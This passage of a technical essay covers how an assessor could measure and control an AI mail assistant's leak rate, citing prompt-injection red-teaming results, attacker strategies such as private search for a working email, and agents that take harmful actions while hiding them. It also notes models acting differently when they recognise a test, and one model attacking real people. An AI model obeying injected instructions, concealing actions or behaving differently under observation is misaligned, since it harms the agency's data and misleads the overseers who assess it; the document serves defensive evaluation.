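Here $p_j$ is the chance of a leak in scenario $j$, $\mu$ sets the assistant's overall tendency to leak, and $u_j$ is how much riskier or safer that scenario is than average. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a leak, which keeps every $p_j$ between 0 and 1. The analyst assumes that the values of $u_j$ follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the results. A wide curve means that leaks cluster in certain scenarios, while a narrow one means that the chance of a leak is similar in most scenarios.

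NIST's *New Report* summarizes a test of the approach on 22 models and three well-known benchmarks, which cover graduate-level science, varied reasoning tasks and general knowledge in several languages. It shows that some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester who looked only at benchmark accuracy would have judged one model better, even though its lead might not hold on new questions. The statistical mixed models usually gave narrower ranges of uncertainty than simple averaging, but they required more assumptions.

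One study split the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Some of the models it tested averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one on reading small tables and the other on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. An agency would find the table pattern easier to fix.

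The difficulty ratings that question writers gave the science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and models, or that the ratings may have been wrong. If the first explanation is right, an assessor who fills a test with requests that seem tricky may miss the ones the assistant handles badly.

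Government testers already use mixed models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes them as the standard technique for grouped data and explains their use in defense trials, where results from the same day tend to be similar. For the assistant, they will help most if it fails fairly often. The simple bound is safer if there are only one or two leaks in several hundred runs, because so few failures give very little information about the bell curve and the result depends heavily on the assumption that there is one.

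In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft also acknowledges that automated benchmarks work less well for subjective tasks. That limitation applies here, because whether a sentence gives away a bridge's weak point is partly a matter of opinion.

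According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because repetition is the only way to measure consistency. The design effect is a reason for an assessor with a fixed budget to compromise by running a few repeats to see how failures cluster and putting most of the effort into new scenarios.

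The other draft, NIST AI 200-2, came out in August. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organization decides what it wants to know, chooses what to measure, takes the measurements and interprets them. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026), a risk consultant, points out that the draft contains no standard list of tests to pass. The draft warns of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim for it. Marks worries that managers will accept a passing score without asking what passed.

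Comments closed on March 31 for AI 800-2 and on October 6 for AI 200-2, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of either. The final versions may have different numbers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announced a related draft as SP 2400-801, following the government's change of terminology to "super intelligence".

NIST doesn't present any of the three publications as a way to assess security controls, and its announcements and abstracts for them don't mention SP 800-53A. AI 800-3 has the most useful mathematics, but its data concern right and wrong answers to exam questions. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address testing for certification, which is closer to what a control assessor does. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI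 800-2, but it excludes attack testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as measuring the assistant's leak rate. An assessor can borrow from all of these documents, but has to work out alone how they apply to a determination statement.

### Ten thousand messages a day

Suppose the assistant passes the 299-trial plan and the agency then extends the assistant to every office, where it sends 10,000 messages a day. The 1% bound applies only to messages like those the assessor tested, which go to outsiders and draw on marked documents. Perhaps 200 messages a day fit that description, so a 1% rate would mean 2 leaks a day among them, compared with 100 if all 10,000 did.

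| True failure rate | Leaks if all 10,000 daily messages are relevant | Leaks if 200 are | Clean independent trials needed to support the rate as a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 a day | 2 a day | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 a day | 1 a week | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 a day | 5 a year | 29,956 |

The weekly and yearly figures assume five working days a week and 250 a year.

The assistant's true leak rate may well be much lower than the 1% upper bound. But the official who signs the authorization has evidence only that it leaks less than about twice a day, or 500 times a year. To show that the agency should expect less than one leak a year, the assessor would need a bound of 0.002%, which requires about 150,000 trials without a leak, each with a new scenario.

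No one will write 150,000 scenarios about bridges by hand. Another language model could generate them, but they would probably resemble each other in ways that real requests don't, and the design effect would then apply to the whole collection. This kind of testing can easily distinguish an assistant that fails one time in twenty from one that fails one time in a thousand, but it can't practically show that an assistant is safe enough to send sensitive mail in bulk without other safeguards.

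### Who sets the tolerable rate

Critics of this approach ask where the 1% comes from. Neither the catalog nor SP 800-53A gives a figure, and the people closest to the test have reasons to pick a convenient one. A developer will want a rate the assistant can meet, and an assessor on a short contract will want one that takes few trials to check.

The agency could set the tolerable failure rate itself, as it does the number of failed logins it allows. The authorizing official is the natural person to approve the rate, since that official already accepts the system's risk and currently does so without knowing it. If agencies choose different rates, one agency will find it hard to reuse another's findings, but it can at least see that the rates differ, which it could not tell from a bare finding of "satisfied".

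Federal auditors have long worked with tolerable failure rates. Under the Government Accountability Office's financial audit manual, an auditor testing a control such as a supervisor's approval of each payment can check 45 payments. If all were approved, the auditor can conclude with 90% confidence that the control fails less than 5% of the time. The formula is the same, with 0.10 in place of 0.05 because the confidence level is 90% rather than 95%. The military used similar sampling plans for decades to accept or reject shipments of supplies, a practice known as *acceptance sampling*.

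Some security standards already set a maximum failure rate. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines required face and fingerprint recognition systems to match the wrong person no more than once in a thousand attempts. This is probably the best precedent for the assistant, because it limits the error rate of a security mechanism that is expected to make some errors.

The Princeton researchers point to safety engineering, where aircraft systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how bad a failure would be, and suggest that similar thresholds should inform decisions about deploying AI. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so engineers can't test for that rate and instead calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. For software, aviation relies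 on strict rules about how developers write and check the code instead of a measured failure rate. Both methods are hard to apply to a language model, which has no parts with known failure rates and no code that reviewers can check in this way.

These precedents strongly suggest that tolerable failure rates are not new to federal assessment, but they don't establish what the rate should be. An unapproved payment can often be recovered, so a 5% rate that suits a payments office might be far too high for an assistant that handles bridge inspections.

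### Whether a ban can have a failure rate

A lawyer might object that a threshold of "fewer than 1% of cases" would allow some CUI to be sent to outsiders even though the agency bans this, and that an assessor has no authority to make exceptions to the ban.

Supporters can answer that a failure rate describes the evidence without changing the rule. Every leak is still a violation that the agency has to investigate. No amount of testing can show that a failure never happens, and even 299 perfect trials are compatible with a failure rate just under 1%. An assessor who enters "satisfied" after those trials without mentioning a rate accepts the same uncertainty but doesn't record it.

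This is a good answer to the charge that the number permits leaks, but it doesn't settle which finding the assessor should enter. If the agency reads its ban strictly and only the assistant's behavior enforces it, the finding should still be "other than satisfied", and the report should include the measured rate so that the official knows roughly how many leaks to expect.

A single rate also counts all leaks equally, whether they reveal an inspector's schedule or which bearing's failure would bring down a bridge. The Princeton researchers recommend reporting worst cases and the spread of severity alongside the average, since a system with rare but catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones. The agency could set one limit for minor disclosures and a much lower one for structural weak points. The lower limit would soon run into the problem of the 150,000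 scenarios, so the agency would have to rely on something besides the assistant to prevent the worst disclosures.

How much the failure rate matters also depends on whether a person checks the assistant's messages before they go out. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to work alone. If an engineer reads each message and catches three in four leaks, a leak rate of 1% falls to 0.25%. The agency would also have to measure the engineer's catch rate, which will probably fall once people get used to approving messages that look fine.

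### Which requests the test cases stand for

The hardest objection to answer is that a bound applies only to the population from which the assessor drew the test cases. Suppose 90% of relevant requests are routine, with a leak rate of 0.1%, and the other 10% involve scanned documents, with a leak rate of 5%. The overall rate is about 0.6%, so the assistant meets the 1% limit. An assessor who wrote half the test cases about scanned documents would measure about 2.6%, which is correct for that mix of requests, and would almost certainly fail the assistant.

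The agency can avoid arguing about the mix of requests by setting a separate bound for each kind. It would then learn that scanned documents are the problem, which is more useful than either overall figure. However, this requires another 299 clean trials for every category.

The most direct way to make test cases representative is to draw them at random from real requests. If 2% of the assistant's messages are relevant, someone would have to sort through about 15,000 to find 299 relevant ones, though at 10,000 messages a day the agency would have enough within two days. These records don't exist before the assistant goes into service, so the assessor has to start with invented requests or a small pilot, perhaps one in which a person approves every message, and then repeat the measurement on real traffic. The result describes how staff used the assistant in the period it covers, so a new office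 with different work would need its own measurement.

The test cases also have to stay secret from the developer. A developer who can see the 299 scenarios can adjust the system prompt until the assistant passes all of them, and the assessor then can't rely on the bound for other scenarios. NIST takes this precaution in a program it announced in July 2026, which tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The bridge agency could do the same on a small scale by having the assessor keep the scenarios and give the developer only a description of each type of failure.

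Even a secret, representative set of requests from staff represents only what staff ask. NIST's limit for face and fingerprint systems similarly covers only strangers who make no effort to pass as someone else. Someone who wants the inspection report and can send an email to the mailbox will choose the wording most likely to get it, even if that wording is rare in ordinary mail.

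## Why a measured rate may not hold against an attacker

A stranger who wants the bridge agency's inspection findings can choose the wording of an email and send another if the first fails. Specialists disagree about how far to rely on a measured failure rate against such an attacker. In June 2026, after 6,000 public attempts to hijack one AI assistant failed, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. He advised against using such an assistant where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Six thousand failed attempts would support an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate only if the next attempt resembled the earlier ones.

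The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's group for testing advanced AI models, sees more value in measurement. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* accepts that attackers constantly adapt but argues that measured rates can still help customers compare the risks of different models.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the assistant leaks the report when the mailbox contains email $x$, and let $w(x)$ be that email's share of ordinary mail. An assessor who draws test cases from ordinary mail estimates the average

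$$\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)$$

while an attacker looks for the email that achieves

$$\max_x\, p(x)$$

An malicious email that succeeds every time but makes up only a billionth of ordinary mail adds just a billionth to the average success rate. The assessor will almost certainly never sample it, but an attacker who searches well may find it.

If the agency uses a commercial model, an attacker can buy access to the same one, write a plausible system prompt, try thousands of emails in private and then send the agency only the best. An alarm that detects repeated attempts on the agency's mailbox would miss these private trials.

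### The agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, measured how much this kind of search can matter. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings, each with its own tools for the agent: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank.

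In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent reads contains a prompt injection with a different task, which AgentDojo calls the *injection task*. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. The stranger's email to the bridge agency would fit this design.

The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing and extending the framework. The government's version also removed some low-quality tasks, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The staff added injection tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and sending a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent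 frequently carried out all three.

The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to develop new attacks aimed at this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace. They tested the attacks on user tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The model was the same in both measurements. An assessor who ran only the published attacks would have reported a rate of 11%. That was accurate for those attacks, but an attacker willing to develop new ones would have succeeded more than seven times as often. The testers had held back some tasks, so the higher rate could not be explained merely by wording fitted to the examples they had seen. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the bridge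 agency's files or tools.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% doesn't show how current models would perform. But any test that uses a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness as the test that produced the 11%, however new the model.

### What 25 attempts revealed

CAISI also tested how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success rate. It used five injection tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate on a single attempt was 57%. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

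That is a large increase, but much smaller than chance alone would produce. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 0.57, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been

$$0.43^{25} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

or less than one in a billion. The success rate would have been practically 100%. The 80% figure makes sense only if some scenarios resisted far more than others. With $J$ scenarios, each with its own success probability $p_j$, the expected share that an attacker breaks within $k$ attempts is

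$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[1-(1-p_j)^k\right]$$

For a given average, this share is highest when all the $p_j$ are equal. Suppose an attack works 71% of the time in four scenarios out of five and never works in the fifth. The average success rate is then 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25, which matches CAISI's figures. Other mixtures would also match them, and CAISI did not show that the most resistant scenarios were immune. An attack that fails 25 times in a scenario could still succeed there about one time in ten.

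Later tests show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, performed on a benchmark by the AI security testing company Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes July 2026 figures from Anthropic for its own models and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below gives the rate expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

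| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent and equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% in 25 | Practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Only the last three rows come from the same test, so the others can't be used to compare the models' safety. But in every row, scaling up the single-attempt rate would have overestimated a persistent attacker's success, in one case by 36 percentage points. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would have badly underestimated it. An assessor learns little more about ordinary use by repeating a request, but repetition is worthwhile here because attackers do it.

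The average combines attacks that differ in harm as well as in difficulty. In CAISI's tests, it was easy to get the agent to download and run a malicious script, which would let an attacker do almost anything else on the user's computer. Stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often but would have done far more damage than sending a harmless email. The bridge agency could have a low overall hijacking rate but a high rate for attacks aimed at the inspection report, the one thing an attacker is likely to want. The assessor should therefore write a separate determination statement for each serious attacker goal.

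### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

A few staff testers can try only a limited number of ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public Gray Swan competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

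In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. A program usually checked the action, and a language model usually judged the reply. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and then leave it out of the inbox summary it gave the user.

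An assessor who watches only what the assistant says would miss such an attack, and could be misled even by a refusal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with two common toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused. The bridge agency's assessor therefore has to check the outgoing mail, regardless of what the assistant has told the engineer.

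The competition's 0.5% is hard to convert into a security finding. It is the number of successes divided by all attempts, including those by beginners and those that skilled participants made while working out an idea. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so it failed roughly 60 times. If beginners had made another 10,000 unsuccessful attempts, the rate would have fallen to about 0.27% with no change in the model. The number of scenarios in which participants broke a model is closer to what an official needs. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

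Many of the successes were also near copies of each other. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but still found 63 successful attacks, all from one participant, that differed only slightly. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes this as a wider problem with *red-teaming*, in which testers try to break a system as an attacker would. A larger number of successes may be one attack repeated. Counting every copy as an independent trial exaggerates the evidence, as it does when an assessor reruns one scenario ten times.

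Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less but might also be more skilled or more patient than the average participant, so "upper bound" is too strong. For nearly all the models, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the competition ended, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

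The comparison between models is more reliable because their order stayed largely the same throughout and most of them faced a similar number of different attackers. CAISI therefore has a fair case that these results can help an agency choose a model.

The results also help an assessor decide where to get attacks. When the researchers reran some of the successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5. An assessor who develops attacks on a cheap, weak model and then tries them on a strong one may see them all fail, but this would be weak evidence that the strong model is secure.

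### Results for newer models

Resistance has improved a great deal since the competition. According to TechFeed, the benchmark in which 2.0% of attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, AISI and CAISI to replace an older benchmark on which Claude models had become nearly perfect. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI also says that its latest models have saturated the usual robustness tests, and describes a model it trained to find new attacks automatically.

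Even a collection of 1,130 recorded attacks is a fixed list. Opus 5's low rate is good evidence that already known attacks rarely work on it, but does not show how it would do against someone who spent a month attacking Opus 5 in particular. When attacks were tailored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

Results also vary with the setting and with any protections around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* covers Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. In a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapted to the model got through on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. The 31% in the headline is for a web browser, where professional red-teamers attacked the agent in 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. The coding figures alone would have given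 an agency a poor idea of the risk in the browser. An agency using a mail assistant would need to test it separately, with the safeguards its staff will have.

Chen and colleagues reported much higher rates in May 2026. They built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail and PayPal, and an automated attacker to find weaknesses in agents that use them. The most robust agent they tested still failed more than 25% of the time. The attacker could tamper with both an agent's tools and the content it read, and tampering with tools was more effective. A stranger who can only send email to the bridge agency has fewer options. However, agents were more vulnerable in email and calendar programs than in financial ones, and more vulnerable to data theft than to requests for offensive text. Both findings are a concern for the agency's assistant, which handles email about bridges.

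There is less public evidence about the latest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but notes one respect in which the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions. PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial reason to find successful attacks, claims that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If the claim is right, an assessor using any other benchmark would have recorded no failures for a model that attackers can break.

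Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its competition for agents in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. The competition should produce more data.

### When the assistant recognizes a test

All these measurements depend on the model behaving in a test as it would in use. A language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as a mailbox with only eleven messages, all from people with implausible names, including one that asks for a secret file. If the model is then more careful than usual, the measured rate will be lower than the rate in use.

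Suppose the assistant leaks in 1% of real cases, but recognizes 80% of the assessor's tests and never leaks in those. The measured rate would be 0.2%. An assistant with a true rate of 1% should pass the 299-trial plan only 5% of the time, but this one would pass about 55% of the time. More trials of the same kind would make the assessor more confident in the 0.2% figure without correcting it.

The example is deliberately extreme, and nobody knows the real numbers for an assistant like the agency's, but there is evidence that the problem exists. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, and that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

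Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models take account of being in a test by examining their internal workings during automated audits. It found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, an assessor can say that a measured rate may be wrong but can't correct it.

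A model that thinks its situation is simulated may also behave worse, so the measured rate could err in either direction. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Likewise, if the assistant sends the report to a stranger and its reasoning mentions a test, a control assessor should still record a leak, since the assistant may one day mistake a real request for a test.

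The agency can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work. With the authorizing official's permission, the assessor could plant a harmless imitation of an attack in a copy of an actual mailbox. The copy would contain a made-up report in place of the real one, and the attack would use an outside address that the agency controls. Comparing the result with that of a more artificial version would give some idea of how much the setting matters. If the assistant leaks the report in 2% of the realistic cases and 0.2% of the artificial ones, the assessor should distrust the artificial tests. Similar rates would be reassuring, but the assistant might have recognized both versions as tests.

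### Reporting how much work an attack took

SP 800-53A's guidance on penetration testing already recommends gauging how hard an attacker has to work. The federal government similarly rates the cabinets that agencies use for classified papers partly by how long they hold out, without claiming that they are impossible to open. A Class 6 cabinet must resist 20 hours of work by someone trying to open it without leaving a trace.

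Testers have begun to report AI security in these terms, mostly for *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, the time the institute's testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but every system remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

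*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, measures how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from four models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency can use the same measure but can't rely on these results, because a model that resists a malicious user may not resist a malicious email equally well.

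For the assistant, an assessor could write a finding like this:

*Two experienced testers, with the system prompt and a private copy of the assistant, spent 40 hours each trying to obtain a marked report by email. They did not succeed.*

Knowing that professionals failed after 80 hours of effort is more useful to an authorizing official than a rate of 0.2%, because the official can compare those hours with the effort a likely attacker would make. The result is reassuring if that attacker is a disgruntled contractor with only a weekend to spend, but much less so if it is a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more than 80 hours.

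The finding doesn't give the least effort that would work. Other testers might have succeeded in an afternoon. The effort can also fall suddenly, because anyone can copy a successful email, whereas a burglar who has spent 20 hours on one cabinet faces the same work on the next. In the competition, one participant's template worked in 21 scenarios. If somebody publishes an attack on the agency's model, the effort falls from 80 hours to the time it takes to paste a paragraph. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red may reduce the human effort even without a leak, so the assessor should state how much computing the testers used as well as how many hours they worked.

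### Attackers who adapt and tests they haven't seen

CAISI addresses the gap between 11% and 81% by letting testers adapt their attacks to the system under test. At the bridge agency, testers would work on the assistant itself, with its system prompt, tools and safeguards in place. They would revise each email based on what the assistant did with the previous one.

Assessors should develop attacks on one set of tasks and measure them on another. Otherwise they may report a high success rate for an email that works only when one engineer makes a particular request about one bridge. As with ordinary test cases, the developer shouldn't see the attacks beforehand. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for current models but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

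A finding from such a test might say:

*After five days of work on this version, the testers obtained the report in 3 of 40 scenarios that they had not used in developing their attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, they obtained it in 7.*

Even one confirmed leak is enough for a finding of "other than satisfied" if the statement says that the assistant must not send reports to strangers. A clean result is much weaker evidence. If the testers had obtained nothing in 40 scenarios, the assessor could say that these people failed with these methods, but not that the true rate was below some figure for attackers in general, because nobody can draw a random sample of all future attackers.

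The time and money needed to do this well are a serious objection. Chen and colleagues' platform took 17 specialists 20 months and more than 16,000 hours, plus $120,000 for access to models. The agency should need less, because that platform was built for many agents and many kinds of attack, and the agency can reuse public tools. But an assessor with two weeks for several hundred controls can't run five days of adaptive attacks on one of them. In practice a specialist team would have to run the tests, and the assessor would examine its report, as assessors already do with laboratory tests of commercial products.

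### Testing again after every change

A rate measured last spring may already be wrong, and the current rate may be lower. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 soon after the 31% browser rate was measured. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the new model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. An official who relied on the older figure would have rejected an assistant that now resists nearly all the attacks testers tried.

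Changes meant to improve security can also weaken it. In the research that Zorz describes, training agents on more prompt injection attacks made them easier to hijack. If the bridge agency's vendor announces that it has trained its model on a large new collection of attacks, the agency should wait for its own test results before relaxing any other safeguard.

With each retest, the assessor can put a date and a configuration on the finding:

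*These results are for the model version, system prompt, tools and safeguards in use on December 1, 2026.*

That prevents anyone from unknowingly applying the result to a different assistant. It doesn't protect the agency from an attack invented on December 2, when no component has changed since the assessment. Under RA-5, a new attack on the agency's model should prompt another test, but only once the agency hears of it.

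## Putting the control in code outside the model

If testers fail to get the inspection report out of the bridge agency's assistant, the agency learns only that those testers failed. The US Air Force had the same problem more than fifty years ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Teams of testers, called tiger teams, had broken into such systems in every known attempt. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that even a failed attempt would leave "the security state of the system" unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team.

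The expert panel behind that report concluded that the Air Force could not make existing systems secure by patching them and had to design security in from the start. Some security researchers now propose the same approach for language models. They assume that a model will sometimes produce a request that shouldn't be carried out, so they put the control in ordinary code at the point where the model's output becomes an action. In the assistant, that point is after the software recognizes a tool call and before it runs the function.

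### The reference monitor and AC-25

Security engineers call the mechanism from the Air Force study a *reference monitor*. The main threat in the study was a malicious user who could write any program and run it on the shared machine. A reference monitor checks every access such a program attempts. The assistant's model can write any tool call, much as that user could write any program.

NIST's catalog includes the idea as control AC-25. The text, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires a monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". Each property rules out a different way for the control to fail:

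- *Always invoked* means that no action gets around the check. If the assistant can also run a script that connects to a mail server, checking its mail tool does not stop the script.
- *Tamperproof* means that neither the model nor anyone influencing it can change the monitor or the data it relies on. The agency couldn't keep the list of permitted recipients in a folder where the assistant saves documents.
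- *Small enough* means that people can read all of the code and test every kind of case. A rule that compares a recipient with a list fits on a page.

None of NIST's baselines includes AC-25, so an agency that wants it has to add it. The official discussion, in Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor*, describes the enforcement mechanism as a key component of an operating system. A check on an assistant's tool calls runs on top of an operating system and depends on it, so a strict assessor might not accept the check as meeting AC-25. Even if the agency doesn't select AC-25, the control's three properties are a good guide to what an assessor should verify before relying on any enforcement point for AC-4 or another access control.

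### Permissions that belong to the user

The simplest measure is to run the assistant's tools with the engineer's own permissions. Developers often connect an assistant to an agency's files through a *service account*, a login that belongs to the software and can open whatever any user might need. An engineer with no right to see personnel files could then ask the assistant for one, and only a refusal by the model would stop the engineer from getting it. If the search tool passes on the engineer's identity instead, the file server refuses the request, just as it would if the engineer tried to open the file directly.

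This does nothing about the stranger's email, because the engineer is allowed to open the inspection report. The assistant has become what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that uses one person's authority to carry out another's instructions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) uses the term for any agent that a prompt injection has hijacked. The remedy is to limit the assistant's permissions to what the current task needs, rather than everything the engineer may do. If the engineer has asked for a summary of the week's mail, the assistant doesn't need permission to send anything.

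### A gateway that checks each tool call

A *tool gateway* enforces these narrower permissions. It receives each call the model writes, compares the tool's name and arguments with a policy, and either runs the function or returns a refusal. Its decision can also depend on who signed in, what they asked for and what the model has read since, whereas the agency's mail gateway receives only finished messages.

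A gateway's strength depends on how carefully it interprets the arguments of a tool call. Aljumaily and colleagues built four gateways and tested each with 33 harmful variants of tool calls. Some variants added a recipient to a list, and others used an address that resembled a trusted one.

| What the gateway checks | Harmful variants it would admit, of 33 |
|---|---|
| Only whether the tool is allowed | 27 |
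| Arguments, with simple comparisons | 18 |
| Arguments, with comparisons hardened against tricks | 6 |
| Arguments against what the task needs, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 |

They then put two small language models behind these gateways and ran 156 attacks on each combination. With no defense, the attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the smaller model and 86% on the larger. Behind the strictest gateway, the models still wrote the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks succeeded. All of those successes came from one task, in which the attacker got the model to put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write.

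The simple and hardened argument checks performed about equally well in these runs. Attacks succeeded 10% of the time against the simple check and 9% against the hardened one on the smaller model, and 21% and 22% on the larger. The attacks came from a fixed set that didn't vary the form of the arguments, so they never exposed the weaker gateway's faults. An assessor who tested only by attacking the model would have rated the two gateways equally, although one lets through three times as many harmful variants as the other. To detect that difference, the assessor has to write calls with unusual argument forms by hand.

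Someone also has to turn the agency's written policy into rules that the gateway can apply. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) have a language model draft the rules once, in advance, and an ordinary program check them for defects. The gateway then applies the rules without using a model. Yu and colleagues tested the gateway on AgentDojo's simulated bank, with 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, running each pairing twice. The attacker's success rate fell from 46.5% to zero. The agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the gateway and 79.2% without it, but with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

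Yu and colleagues ran the same test on Progent, an earlier system that also checks calls with ordinary code but has a model write a new policy for each request. Attacks on Progent succeeded 5.6% of the time, and it completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Three-quarters of the successful attacks involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request said whose account to pay, so a policy based on it couldn't restrict the payee. Progent's developers report no successful attacks when people write the policies by hand, so the weakness was probably in the generated policies rather than the code that enforced them.

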